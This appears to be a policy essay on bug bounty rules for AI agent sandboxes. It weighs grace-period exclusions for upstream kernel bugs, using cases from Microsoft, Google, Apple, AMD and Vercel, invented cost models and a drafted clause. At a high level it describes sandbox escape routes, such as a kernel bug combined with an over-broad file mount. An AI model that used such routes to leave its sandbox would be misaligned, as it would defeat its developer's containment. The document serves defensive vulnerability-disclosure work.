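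### Exposed installations on days 7 and 30

A hypothetical example shows how these delays combine. It considers three cases: the developer ships a fix at the directive's 3-day limit, ships it at the 14-day limit, or has nothing to ship for more than a month. The third case is realistic because Ubuntu still had not finished fixing some kernel branches 35 days after the SharedRoot bug became public.

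The assumptions are:

- **Starting point:** the bug becomes public on day 0, and all 100,000 installations are vulnerable.
- **Hosted agent:** the developer fixes every server on the date shown.
- **Local agent:** the developer releases a new virtual machine image on the date shown.
- **Prompt users:** 90% of local users update with a half-life of 3 days after the release.
- **Slow users:** the other 10% don't update within the month.
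- **No other protection:** neither the developer nor the users block the attack by changing settings.

The update rates are invented. The 10% is close to the long tail in Qualys' data, but that tail covers a full year and other kinds of software.

| Fix deployed or image released | Hosted, day 7 | Hosted, day 30 | Local, day 7 | Local, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 0 | 0 | 45,700 | 10,200 |
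| Day 14 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 12,200 |
| After day 30 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In the top row, for example, local users have had four days to update by day 7. The number still exposed is 10,000 + 90,000 × 0.5^(4/3), or about 45,700.

The developer's release date matters most on day 7. By day 30, almost the same number of people are exposed whether the developer released the patched image on day 3 or day 14, and nearly all of them are users who are slow to update. A researcher's report can do little for these users because the fix is already available to them. A report can do much more before the developer ships a fix, because the developer could still narrow the sandbox's access to files or disable the vulnerable feature.

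The result is sensitive to how fast prompt users update. If the number of unpatched installations among them halved every 21 days, about the rate in the first weeks of Qualys' curve, an image released on day 14 would leave 63,100 local installations exposed on day 30 instead of 12,200. A developer should therefore replace the assumed 3-day half-life with one estimated from its own version counts before relying on a calculation like this one.

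## How exclusions change what researchers report

A report that arrives before the fix can help nearly every user, but a researcher has to find the problem and decide to report it. A developer that excludes recent upstream bugs assumes it will lose few useful reports. No published study appears to have tested that assumption directly. The closest evidence comes from companies that changed what they pay for or how much they pay, and from surveys of the people they pay.

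### Microsoft's wider scope

Microsoft extended its bounty to other people's code in December 2025. Since then, it has received more than 300 additional reports and paid more than $800,000 for flaws that its earlier rules would not have rewarded, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The yearly totals below come from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*, and the averages are calculated from them.

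| | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | $17 million | $20 million | +18% |
| Researchers paid | 344 | 562 | +63% |
| Eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 | +72% |
| Average per eligible report | $11,600 | $7,900 | −32% |
| Average per researcher | $49,400 | $35,600 | −28% |

The newly covered flaws accounted for about 4% of the money paid that year. Dividing $800,000 by 300 gives roughly $2,700 per report, about a third of the overall average. This doesn't show that the new reports were less valuable, because the 300 are reports Microsoft received, while the 2,531 are reports it accepted as eligible. If Microsoft paid for only about 100 of the 300, the average payment was about the same as for everything else.

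The wider scope also can't explain most of the growth. Microsoft accepted 1,062 more reports than in the previous year, and the 300 would account for about 28% of that increase even if all of them were eligible. Submissions rose markedly in the second half of the year, which eSecurity Planet attributes to AI. The new policy was in force during the same months, so comparing the periods before and after it mostly measures the effect of better tools. Researchers also submitted nearly 700 reports and earned $2.3 million in rewards through a hacking event called Zero Day Quest.

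Microsoft might have received some of the 300 reports without the policy. It had long given researchers points for valuable reports that no bounty covered (Microsoft, 2026), so some of the $800,000 probably paid for reports that it would once have received for points alone. Some of the 300 may also not have concerned other people's code, because the policy added Microsoft's own domains and corporate infrastructure to the bounty's scope (Microsoft, 2025).

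The policy changed the ownership rule but not the recency rule. Microsoft still pays for bugs in third-party code only where no other bounty exists, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. The results suggest that a large company can reward bugs regardless of who owns the code without overwhelming its budget. A smaller developer with a popular agent might have a different experience.

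### Google's reward increase

The most careful study of bounty incentives is about the size of rewards. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to examine its July 2024 increase in the maximum reward for its most sensitive products, from $31,337 to $101,010. They counted distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities reported from January 2023 to December 2024. The programs that raised their rewards received 957 from 487 researchers. Two other Google programs, which kept their rewards about the same, were the comparison group and received 367 from 199 researchers.

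Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. Across all vulnerabilities, it was 36.6 / 177, or about 0.21, so doubling the average reward was associated with about 21% more reports.

| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
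|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Vulnerabilities reported in the most sensitive products also rose by three a month, from a baseline of well under one. The comparison programs showed no statistically significant change in any category.

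Reports might have been increasing anyway, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a sudden jump in July 2024. Across all vulnerabilities, they found no jump distinguishable from zero. For the most sensitive products, they found a jump of about 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.028). They are cautious about calling this cause and effect. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table at the same time, so some of the jump could reflect how its staff classified reports.

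The increase attracted a small group of very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall. Researchers who already knew the program turned to more valuable targets. The share of vulnerabilities in Google's ordinary products fell by about half.

Wang and colleagues suggest that two kinds of people send reports. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Professionals do the work for income and choose work that pays. Getting an agent out of a sandbox usually takes deliberate effort, so the people who can do it are probably closer to the professionals, and a developer should expect them to notice which findings earn a reward.

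These elasticities describe how reports changed when a positive reward grew, so it would be a mistake to use them to predict the effect of an exclusion, which removes the reward entirely or suspends it for 30 days. For a 100% cut, an elasticity of 0.21 would imply 21% fewer reports, which is possible, but 1.34 would imply an impossible 134% fewer.

### What bounty hunters say

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bounty hunters to list what affected their work, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Scope ranked first among the reasons for choosing a program, ahead of the expected reward.

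Scope had a modest lead over reward. The statistical model gives each factor a weight, and the probability that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's weight divided by the sum of the two. Scope has a weight of 0.156 and reward 0.120, so a hunter would rank scope above reward about 57% of the time. Most interviewees wanted a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. This is a stronger argument against permanently excluding all upstream code than against a one-week grace period, which leaves nearly everything open.

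Unclear scope ranked third among 16 challenges, behind slow responses and disappointing decisions. Ten of the 24 interviewees described frustrating experiences with imprecise rules. Two said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid arguing about whether it was in scope. Two people are too few to extrapolate from, but a developer's own statistics would never include the reports that researchers decided not to send. Anthropic's overlapping 7-day and 30-day clauses could deter a researcher who can't tell which one applies.

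The survey work began in 2019, well before AI tools changed how people find bugs. Akgul and colleagues also review earlier studies, which linked hunters' choices to expected rewards and to the age of a program. Neither these studies nor Google's isolate the effect of recency exclusions. A company with several similar products could measure it by giving the products different grace periods and counting valid reports by the number of days since each upstream bug became public.

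### What a researcher can do with an excluded finding

Suppose a researcher gets an agent out of its sandbox five days after a kernel bug becomes public, then reads that the developer excludes such reports for 30 days.

Researchers may respond to an exclusion by taking their skills elsewhere. This response has the best evidence, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers in Google's reward programs moved toward better-paid targets within a program, but very few moved between programs, which cover different software and demand different knowledge. Agents are more alike, and several use the same sandboxing tools, so a researcher could try the same kernel bug on a competitor's product within hours. The developer with the exclusion would then learn less about its own product than its competitors learned about theirs.

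The researcher could also wait until day 30, though nobody seems to have measured how often people do. Waiting earns a reward only if no one else reports first and the escape still works. If the developer installs a patched kernel on day 14, the researcher will have nothing to demonstrate on day 30. The patch closes the route, but in a case like SharedRoot it would leave the developer's overly broad file connection in place, and the next kernel bug would open the same route. Without a working kernel bug, the program would probably close a report about the connection as theoretical, so the grace period would have lost the report rather than delayed it.

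In public cases, researchers have usually published after a rejection. Accomplish AI and Armadin both published after Anthropic rejected their reports on Cowork. eSecurity Planet describes a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse who released working exploits for unpatched flaws, alleging that Microsoft had mishandled reports and withheld payments. All of them reported first, so these cases show how researchers react to a refusal, not how they react to an exclusion they have read beforehand. A clear exclusion might prevent some disputes, because researchers would know before working on a report that they would not be paid for it.

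The evidence that exclusions drive people to sell is weak. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers offer far more than bounties do, often by orders of magnitude, but want a much narrower range of bugs. A publicly known kernel bug with a patch on the way is a poor thing to sell. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) raises the possibility that legal programs will absorb more of the routine findings as AI makes them cheaper. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive after frustrating experiences with programs. That is a reason to treat people decently, but it is only weak evidence that grace periods lead people to sell.

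Some researchers report without pay. Eight of the 24 interviewees had motives that mattered more to them than money, and one reported bugs regardless of pay because "I just want to make companies secure." Developers can't assume the people with the rarest skills feel the same way. Still, unpaid reporting is common enough that developers should always accept reports of failures they exclude from rewards.

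### AMD's updater

The chipmaker AMD nearly lost a report of a serious flaw because its bounty program closed the report instead of only declining to pay for it. In *The RCE that AMD wouldn't fix*, MrBruh describes finding the flaw in AMD's update software by accident in January 2026, while looking into an annoying window on his new computer. He reported it on 6 February. The program closed the report the same day because its rules excluded that type of attack, and he published his findings a few hours later.

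The post attracted a lot of attention. AMD reopened the report the next day and asked MrBruh to take the post down, which he did. According to AMD (2026), fixed versions of three products came out between 13 March and 29 May. AMD rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity and credited him but never paid him. He had to wait until 9 June, 123 days after his report, to publish again. He estimates that a report in scope would have earned about $10,000.

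The flaw was in AMD's own code, and its age had nothing to do with the exclusion. The case shows what can go wrong after a program applies an exclusion. AMD was entitled not to pay for this type of attack, but it was wrong to close the report before checking whether users needed a fix. Its security team told the researcher that it was happy to review reports the bounty had rejected, but only after he had published.

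AMD later changed its rules so that researchers need written consent to disclose a flaw even when the program has declared it out of scope, according to a Gamers Nexus account cited by TechSpot. This could easily backfire, because a researcher who expects a rejection would earn no money by reporting and would give up the freedom to publish. Someone who reads the rule carefully might publish without telling AMD.

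MrBruh says his reports to AMD, Google, ASUS and other companies have earned him nothing, but he kept reporting, which is better evidence of goodwill than most survey answers. He also wrote that agreeing to take the post down was the wrong choice, so AMD may have lost some of that goodwill.

### Apple's submission cap

Apple limited the number of reports rather than their subject. In June 2026 it capped how many open reports a researcher can have, with a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher quota.

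Bynario, a seven-person security company, soon hit the limit. It had reported eight flaws to Apple in all of 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. TechSpot reports that the limit initially blocked five of Bynario's submissions, while MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that the company sent five before reaching it. In both accounts, the limit delayed the report on the full-control flaw. Apple contacted Bynario after the company spoke to the Financial Times.

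The delay was similar in length to a grace period, but Bynario's flaw was still private, as far as anyone has reported, so a month's delay mattered only if somebody else found it. During a grace period, the upstream bug is already public, so a month without the researcher's report is more dangerous unless the developer has worked out for itself how the bug affects its product.

Apple's cap also applied to careful and careless reports alike. A recency exclusion at least targets reports that a developer has some reason to expect it doesn't need. If the aim is to save reviewers' time, requiring proof is a better filter than a cap or a recency exclusion. Under its guidelines, Apple already does this for researchers it has suspended for repeated ineligible reports. It still processes their submissions if they include a captured secret value that only a successful attack could reach, or a complete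 demonstration in a virtual machine.

### When reports swamp the staff

The first argument for exclusions is the burden on the people who have to read the reports. In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received dozens of reports that didn't show a concrete vulnerability, according to ITPro. TechSpot reports that staff confirmed more than 15% of curl's bounty reports before AI-written ones began arriving in large numbers, but under 5% in 2025. The number of reports they read for each real flaw therefore rose from fewer than seven to more than 20.

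Google paused product reports to its open-source program in October 2026 for the same reason. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) notes that Google had warned in March of a huge increase in AI-generated reports, including some about bugs that did not exist. Markovic reports that when Google paused the reports, it pointed researchers to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects rather than for reports of flaws in them.

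Perhaps the clearest reason for strict rules comes from Apple, which says that investigating ineligible reports can keep its staff from dealing quickly with serious ones. A developer that pays for every kind of report may end up paying no rewards at all, like curl. On this view, excluding one class of report is the smaller loss, because it keeps the program open for the rest. AppSec Santa, a newsletter by a former security vendor, adds that exclusions protect a fixed budget from an unlimited supply of clever submissions.

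These are good arguments for filtering, but weaker ones for filtering by recency. Curl and Google were mainly overwhelmed by reports that were wrong, whereas a grace period excludes reports that may be right but rely on a recent bug. It won't affect someone who invents a flaw in the developer's own code, and someone who submits whatever a chatbot produces may never read the rules. Even a serious hunter admitted to Akgul and colleagues that he sometimes forgets to read the whole scope. An exclusion lets staff close a report based on a recent bug sooner, but they still have to open it and identify the bug.

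The budget argument also looks weaker after Microsoft's expansion, which accounted for about 4% of its bounty spending. A developer with less money could set a yearly limit on this class of report, which would control the cost without discouraging the first researcher with something useful to send.

### Races after a disclosure

Everybody can start testing a recent upstream bug at the same time, a problem that invented bugs don't cause. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that after a bug report becomes public, "everyone will be trying to score the same issue on different programs."

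Even if a developer pays only for the first valid report, it still has to examine all of them. If 40 reports arrive in the week after a disclosure and each takes three hours to check, staff will spend 120 hours on them when they should be replacing the kernel. Schiphol gives this kind of reason for its two-week exclusion, and it is the best argument for having one. The developer also can't ask the researchers to coordinate, since none of them knows who else is working on the bug.

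Races may also reward the wrong work, because someone who adapts a public exploit in an afternoon could beat someone who spends a week finding out why the sandbox failed and how to repair it. If developers pay well for easy exploit chains, professionals may spend less time looking for unknown flaws in the developer's own code. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that the share of reports on ordinary products fell when rewards rose elsewhere.

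With a grace period, researchers still race to submit first, but they do it on the first eligible day. If an escape still works on day 30, everyone who has been waiting will want to submit it that morning. There will probably be fewer submissions, because the developer may have patched the escape by then and some researchers will have lost interest. The developer will also miss reports from researchers who found something on day 2 and went to a competitor.

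The checking time is easier to reduce than the number of entrants. If the developer can use a secret value to confirm an escape in ten minutes, the same 40 reports take less than seven hours. Identifying which reports reveal different mistakes by the developer would take longer, but those are the ones worth reading. The diversion of effort is harder to address. The obvious response seems to be a lower reward for chains that add little to a public exploit.

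### News the developer already has

A developer that pays for a report of a widely publicized kernel bug is buying information it already has. The bounty may also add to the danger by encouraging people to build working exploits before users have patched.

This argument is very strong for some products. A developer that relies on containers alone should assume that a bug giving full control of the host's kernel will let an agent out. A report proving it would only confirm what the developer's engineers should have concluded within an hour of reading the disclosure. They need time to install the fix, and more demonstrations don't change what they have to do.

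The argument is weaker when the developer has built more than one barrier. The kernel bug in SharedRoot was public before Accomplish AI's report, but it was much less obvious that Anthropic's file connection would let the bug expose the user's Mac. Either Anthropic's engineers learned this from the report, or they already knew it and had a reason to narrow the connection weeks earlier.

A developer can write this distinction into its rules by basing eligibility on whether it already knew about the problem, not on the bug's age. For its open-source bounty, Microsoft requires that a vulnerability was not "previously reported to, or otherwise known by, Microsoft." If a developer applied a similar test to the whole chain, not just the kernel bug, it would reject the twentieth container escape but accept the first report of an overly broad file connection.

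Researchers can't check a knowledge test themselves, because only the developer can see what it knew. Five of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed suspected companies of tricking researchers to avoid paying. Four said it helped when a program that marked their report as a duplicate added them to the original report, since they could then see that it existed. A date is a cruder test, but anyone can check it, which is an advantage for a grace period. A developer that prefers the knowledge test would need a dated internal record of what it had worked out about the bug, and the willingness to show the researcher enough of it to be believed.

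The risk that a bounty will encourage exploits also depends on when it is offered. The SharedRoot kernel bug already had a public exploit by day 1, so a bounty offered on day 5 would not have given attackers their first one. The bounty might have produced a version adapted to a particular agent, which is more dangerous to that agent's users, but the developer would have received that version privately and in time to act on it.

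## Choosing and drafting the clause

A developer wants to learn about a vulnerability in its sandbox without paying for 40 reports of a problem it already knows about. It can choose from at least six rules for reports that rely on an upstream bug, and the most workable clause probably combines three of them.

### Excluding upstream bugs, permanently or for a time

The bluntest rule is a total exclusion, under which the developer pays nothing for flaws in other people's software. DoorDash, the delivery company, excludes software it doesn't own or operate, even when that software is part of its own applications. Staff can apply this rule in seconds, and it directs researchers to the upstream maintainers, who alone can fix the bug for everyone. It suits a company whose product barely depends on confinement. An agent developer, though, relies on the kernel and the hypervisor for most of its confinement,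 so a total exclusion leaves much of the sandbox outside the bounty's scope.

There is a legal argument for a narrower version. Google explains in the rules of its open-source program that it can't authorize research on systems that belong to other companies. That is a good reason to exclude a supplier's servers, but a weak one to exclude a copy of Linux on the researcher's own laptop. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* generally pays only for flaws in Mozilla's own code, but it makes an exception for third-party libraries that Mozilla builds into applications such as Firefox.

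A fixed grace period is the usual compromise. It gives the developer's staff some time to patch undisturbed, and anyone can check when it ends. Intigriti, a bounty platform, asks for two weeks in its own program and gives its reason in the same words as Schiphol, so at least one of them probably copied the clause. Google's open-source rules set the period at 30 days from the upstream fix and also require the researcher to trigger the flaw in Google's code.

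The length of such a period usually reflects the company's workload more than the danger posed by the flaws. Google's main bounty program has a six-month blackout for newly acquired companies, to allow time for internal review. Mozilla has a gentler rule for flaws newly added to its applications. For seven days after a flaw enters the source code, a report can lose its reward, but only if Mozilla's staff find the flaw themselves in that time. An agent developer could adapt this by refusing payment only where its own staff had identified the exposure first.

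A conditional grace period ends when the developer ships its own fix or misses its published deadline, whichever comes first. After a fix, a researcher can earn a reward only by showing that the escape still works on the new version. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* treat a way around a completed fix as a new vulnerability that deserves its own bounty. After a missed deadline, any working escape qualifies for a reward.

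This rule is attractive because it gives the developer an exclusion period only while the developer is using that time to patch. A company that patches its servers in two days doesn't need 28 more days of exclusion, and one that leaves an old kernel in its virtual machine image can't keep excluding the bug because of its age. The deadline can also be shorter when the danger is greater. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cuts the usual 90-day limit to 7 days if Project Zero finds attackers using the flaw against real users. A bounty could likewise end the grace period once the developer or CISA confirms attacks.

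### Paying for one link, the whole chain or the warning

Under an own-link rule, the developer pays only for its own mistake in a chain. A link counts as the developer's mistake if the developer would still want to change it after everyone had installed the upstream fix. In SharedRoot, the file connection would have been too broad even with a perfect kernel, so it was Anthropic's link. A kernel feature that is harmless except for one bug would not count as the developer's link. The rule therefore directs money to faults that no upstream patch will remove.

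Setting the reward is harder, because a file connection that no agent can reach is worth very little alone. HackerOne tells programs to judge a chain by its overall impact, even if one step is already known or out of scope. In its example, attackers can exploit a server flaw only by also using a redirect flaw the company already knew about. The company should pay for the server flaw at the severity of the combination, but doesn't have to pay again for the redirect. For an agent, this means assuming the kernel has failed and asking what the developer's mistake then exposes.

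Developers could let researchers test that assumption by offering a version of the virtual machine that researchers fully control from the start. Researchers could then look for weak outer barriers without first needing a kernel exploit, so the age of the latest kernel bug would no longer matter.

An impact rule goes further and pays for what the whole chain achieves, whoever owns the code. Microsoft applies one to critical flaws in its online services. Attackers can use every link in the chain, and HackerOne argues that third-party components are effectively part of a company's application because the company chose to build with them. Vercel's sandbox challenge also defined success by the boundary crossed, either the virtual machine or the network firewall outside it. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) lists rewards ranging from $1,000–$5,000 for low-severity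 findings to $25,000–$50,000 for critical ones.

Vercel has also paid for this kind of work in the weeks just after a disclosure. *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) describes the company's response to a flaw that affected Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Vercel had put a temporary block in its firewall, and it paid 116 researchers more than $1 million to find ways past it. It shipped 20 firewall updates in 48 hours as their reports came in. Few companies could justify spending over $50,000 per update, but Vercel's firewall was blocking as many as 2.3 million attempts a day.

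Vercel develops Next.js itself, so the case isn't a pure example of an upstream bug. It is still the best precedent for paying early, because Vercel was paying for information about its own defenses. Proof that the bug existed would have been worthless to it, but an agent developer that applied an impact rule to every report would often pay for such proof.

The cheapest rule is to pay a small first-notice fee to whoever first tells the developer that its product is exposed. HackerOne's *(Best) Practice Makes Perfect* describes a retailer that learned from a researcher about a critical flaw in a database component, a couple of days after the supplier released a patch. The retailer patched within a day, instead of the weeks its normal process would have taken, and paid the researcher $3,000. HackerOne's test is whether a report causes an action or speeds one up. HackerOne sells bounty services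 and picked this case as a success, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but the test is sensible and a developer can apply it by checking its own patching schedule.

Small payments of this kind already exist. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk. Microsoft pays a tenth of the normal reward for an incomplete report in its open-source program, so an incomplete report of a $15,000 flaw earns $1,500. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* allows a partial award as soon as staff have assessed a report, before anyone has written a fix. A $100 fee probably wouldn't interest someone who breaks sandboxes for a living, but $500 might if the evidence took an hour to collect.

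A developer with no money for rewards can still accept reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty payments in 2026 because of invalid AI-generated reports, but it still assesses valid ones, fixes the flaws and credits the finders, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

### A decision procedure

No single rule handles every case well, but a developer can settle most reports by asking five questions in order:

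1. Can the developer patch the flaw or block the route? Blocking includes changing a setting, narrowing the agent's file access or preventing the agent from starting. If the developer can do none of these, it passes the report upstream and pays nothing.
2. Does the report tell the developer something new? Staff compare it with a dated record of what they had already worked out. If the record covers the exposure and the deadline for acting on it hasn't passed, the developer pays nothing and shows the researcher the entry.
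3. Is the developer's own design a link? If it is, the developer pays the full reward for that link, however recent the upstream bug, and asks no further questions about timing.
4. Who is exposed? The deadline should be shorter for a hosted agent, whose customers can do nothing for themselves, than for a local one. The answer also affects the size of the reward, since a route to other customers' data is worse than a route to the tester's own files.
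5. How long has a fix or a workable block been available? Before the deadline, the developer pays the first-notice fee. After it, the developer pays the full reward.

The answer to the first question will rarely be no, because a developer can nearly always stop its agent from starting, even if it is reluctant to. Because the novelty question comes before the design question, repeat reports of the same file connection earn nothing. Asking about design before timing prevents the developer from using a new kernel bug to excuse its own mistake.

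Without the time limit in the second question, a developer could record that it knew about an old kernel, leave the kernel in place for a year and reject every report about it as already known.

If the developer pays the fee and then misses its deadline, it should top up the payment to the full reward. Otherwise a researcher who reports on day 5 would earn less than one who withholds the same finding until after the deadline.

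### Four invented reports

The four reports below are invented. The fixed grace period in them is 30 days from disclosure. For the conditional grace period, the developer has promised to act within 3 days on a hosted agent and 14 days on a local one, counted from when a fix or block first becomes available. CISA's directive uses the same two numbers for somewhat different situations.

- **Old kernel:** A researcher gets a local agent out of its virtual machine 20 days after a kernel bug became public. The Linux distribution packaged a fix on day 2, but the developer's image still contains the old kernel. The developer has also mounted the user's whole home folder in the virtual machine, although the agent needs only one project folder. The developer's records don't mention the mount.
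- **Fast patch:** One day after a disclosure, a researcher uses her own account to show that a hosted agent can reach the server beneath its container. The developer installs the fix on day 2. Its records show that staff had scheduled this before her report arrived.
- **Scanner notice:** Someone sends an automated scanner's list of 12 outdated packages in a local agent's image. The flaws in them have been public, with fixes available, for 60 days. Nothing in the notice shows that the agent can reach any of them or would get anywhere if it did.
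- **Unused setting:** A kernel bug has been public for 5 days and nobody has a fix. A researcher points out that a setting already present in a local agent would block the route, but is off by default. None of the developer's staff had noticed.

| Rule | Old kernel | Fast patch | Scanner notice | Unused setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed grace period | Nothing before day 30 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing before day 30 |
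| Conditional grace period | Full reward, because the deadline passed on day 16 | Nothing, because the developer patched in time | Nothing | Nothing unless the developer misses day 14 |
| Own-link rule | Reward for the file mount | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Impact rule | Full reward | Full reward | Nothing | Full reward |
| First-notice fee | Fee | Nothing, because staff already knew | Nothing | Fee |
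| Five questions together | Full reward for the file mount | Nothing | Nothing | Fee, topped up if the developer misses day 14 |

The scanner notice earns no reward under any rule because it shows no impact. Its age doesn't disqualify it, since the 12 flaws are old enough to pass both grace periods.

An impact rule looks wasteful in the fast-patch case, because the developer would pay its top rate for a bug it was about to fix anyway. That result depends on the invented detail that staff already knew the bug exposed their product. If they had not yet realized this, her report would have been news to them, like the one that warned the retailer, and she would have received the fee under the five questions.

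The own-link rule misses reports like the one about the unused setting. Leaving the setting off was reasonable until the kernel bug appeared, and the developer could turn it off again after the upstream fix, so it isn't really the developer's mistake. If the developer pays only for its own mistakes, researchers have no financial reason to send the report, even though turning the setting on could protect every user the day the report arrives.

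The answer for the old kernel would depend on the date under the conditional grace period but not under the own-link rule. On day 10, the developer would still have had six days to ship a new image, but the file mount would have been just as broad.

### What the rule costs

Suppose the developer of a local agent is deciding whether to exclude reports that rely on recent upstream bugs or to pay for the useful ones. All these numbers are invented:

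- **Volume:** 200 such reports arrive each year if the developer pays, and 40 if it doesn't.
- **Triage:** each report costs $300 to check, or three hours of staff time at $100 an hour.
- **Useful share:** with payment, 5% of the reports are useful, which makes 10.
- **Goodwill:** a fifth of the useful reports, or 2, would arrive without payment.
- **Reward:** the developer pays $5,000 for each useful report and nothing for the others.
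- **Value:** each useful report saves the developer and its users $25,000 in damage and emergency work.

The useful share is close to curl's 2025 confirmation rate, and $5,000 is the boundary between low and moderate severity on Vercel's scale.

| | Exclude | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Rewards | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $12,000 | $110,000 |
| Useful reports | 2 | 10 |
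| Value of useful reports | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Net benefit | $38,000 | $140,000 |

Paying costs $98,000 more and brings in eight more useful reports, so each additional one costs $12,250. If a useful report is worth less than that, the developer should keep the exclusion.

The developer can also work out how many useful reports it needs. Let *N* be the number of reports with payment, *M* the number without, *c* the triage cost, *R* the reward, *V* the value of a useful report and *f* the fraction of useful reports that would arrive anyway. If *s* is the useful share, paying adds (*N* − *M*)*c* + *NsR* in costs and (1 − *f*)*NsV* in value. The two are equal when

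*s* = (*N* − *M*)*c* / (*N* × [(1 − *f*)*V* − *R*]).

With the numbers above, that is 160 × $300 / (200 × $15,000), or 1.6%. The developer breaks even with about three useful reports in 200.

| Change from the example | Break-even useful share |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Triage costs $50 per report instead of $300 | 0.3% |
| Reward is $500 instead of $5,000 | 1.2% |
| Reward is $15,000 instead of $5,000 | 4.8% |
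| A useful report is worth $10,000 instead of $25,000 | 8.0% |

Cutting the reward by 90% makes little difference, and it would drive away some of the people who send useful reports. Making reports quicker to check helps far more. For complete demonstrations, developers could do this with a secret value that only a real escape could reach. They could also sort the researchers, as GitHub now does by running separate public and private programs (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

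In this example, no useful share is high enough to justify a reward of $20,000 or more, because the extra reports would be worth no more than their rewards. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its base reward for critical flaws in core products, including Codex, to as much as $30,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The base reward for exceptional ones stayed at up to $100,000. These amounts may well be worth paying for OpenAI, since a flaw in a product with that many users could do much more than $25,000 of damage. A small developer that paid the same amounts for every chain with a new kernel bug might spend more than the reports are worth.

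The value of a useful report is the hardest of the six numbers to estimate. It is close to zero for a developer that patches everything within three days and has already checked its own file mounts, but it could be in the millions for one that hasn't. The developer can measure the other five after running the program for a year, although it would still have to estimate the report volume under whichever policy it didn't choose.

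### How people could game each rule

Researchers and developers can both take advantage of a badly drafted rule.

| Rule | What a researcher might do | What a developer might do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exclusion | Present an upstream bug as a configuration mistake | Blame a dependency for its own mistake | Ask what would still need changing after the upstream fix |
| Fixed grace period | Hold a finding until the first eligible day | Pick the latest possible starting date | Name the event that starts the clock |
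| Conditional grace period | Hold a finding until the deadline passes | Set an easy deadline, or ship a fix that closes only part of the route | Top up early reports; test whether the escape still works |
| Own-link rule | Split one mistake into several reports | Call every gap an intended design | Pay once per root cause; publish a list of boundaries |
| Impact rule | Fit one public exploit to many products | Play down the impact | Pay only for what is new; publish examples of each severity |
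| First-notice fee | Have a bot send a notice about every new bug | Keep a record so vague that it covers everything | Require evidence from the current product; require records that name the bug and the planned action |

HackerOne tells researchers not to stockpile flaws for use in chains, and DoorDash requires them to report all variants of a bug at once. Neither rule is easy to enforce, because only the researcher knows when they found a flaw. It is better to make waiting to report unprofitable, which is the purpose of the top-up.

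Unusually, Mozilla splits the bounty among everyone who reports the same flaw within 72 hours, so nobody gains much by reporting ten minutes before the others. But if a researcher and a friend both submit a finding that a stranger has also reported, the pair could collect two of the three shares. The rule would work better for an agent developer if later reporters had to add something of their own.

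Paying once per root cause can also be too strict. HackerOne recommends paying in full for the first three reports of a mistake that recurs across a product, then paying a single bonus for the rest. That seems fair when an agent has several over-broad file mounts in different places, because the first report might not lead the developer to look for the others.

The developer's record is the easiest thing to abuse, because only the developer can see it. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry on the day it adds the entry. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the entry, but a researcher who later sees the entry can check that nobody has altered it since the fingerprint was published. A developer unwilling to do this should probably use a fixed date instead.

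### A model clause

The following wording turns the five questions into a policy. It combines the own-link rule, the conditional grace period and the first-notice fee. The developer chooses the figures in brackets.

> **Reports that rely on bugs in other people's software**
>
> 1. We accept any report that an agent, or code it runs, can leave its sandbox in a supported version of our product, no matter who wrote the flawed code.
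> 2. If our own code or configuration is a link in the chain, we pay the full reward for that link, however old the other bugs are. A link is ours if we would still need to change it after the upstream fix.
> 3. If the chain relies only on an upstream bug, we pay $[500] to the first person who tells us that our product is exposed, unless our dated records show that we already knew.
> 4. We pay the first reporter the full reward instead, even if we already knew, if we have neither fixed nor blocked the route within [3] days for hosted products or [14] days for local ones. We count from the day a fix for the version we use, or a workable block, first becomes available. We also pay the full reward for an escape that still works after our fix.
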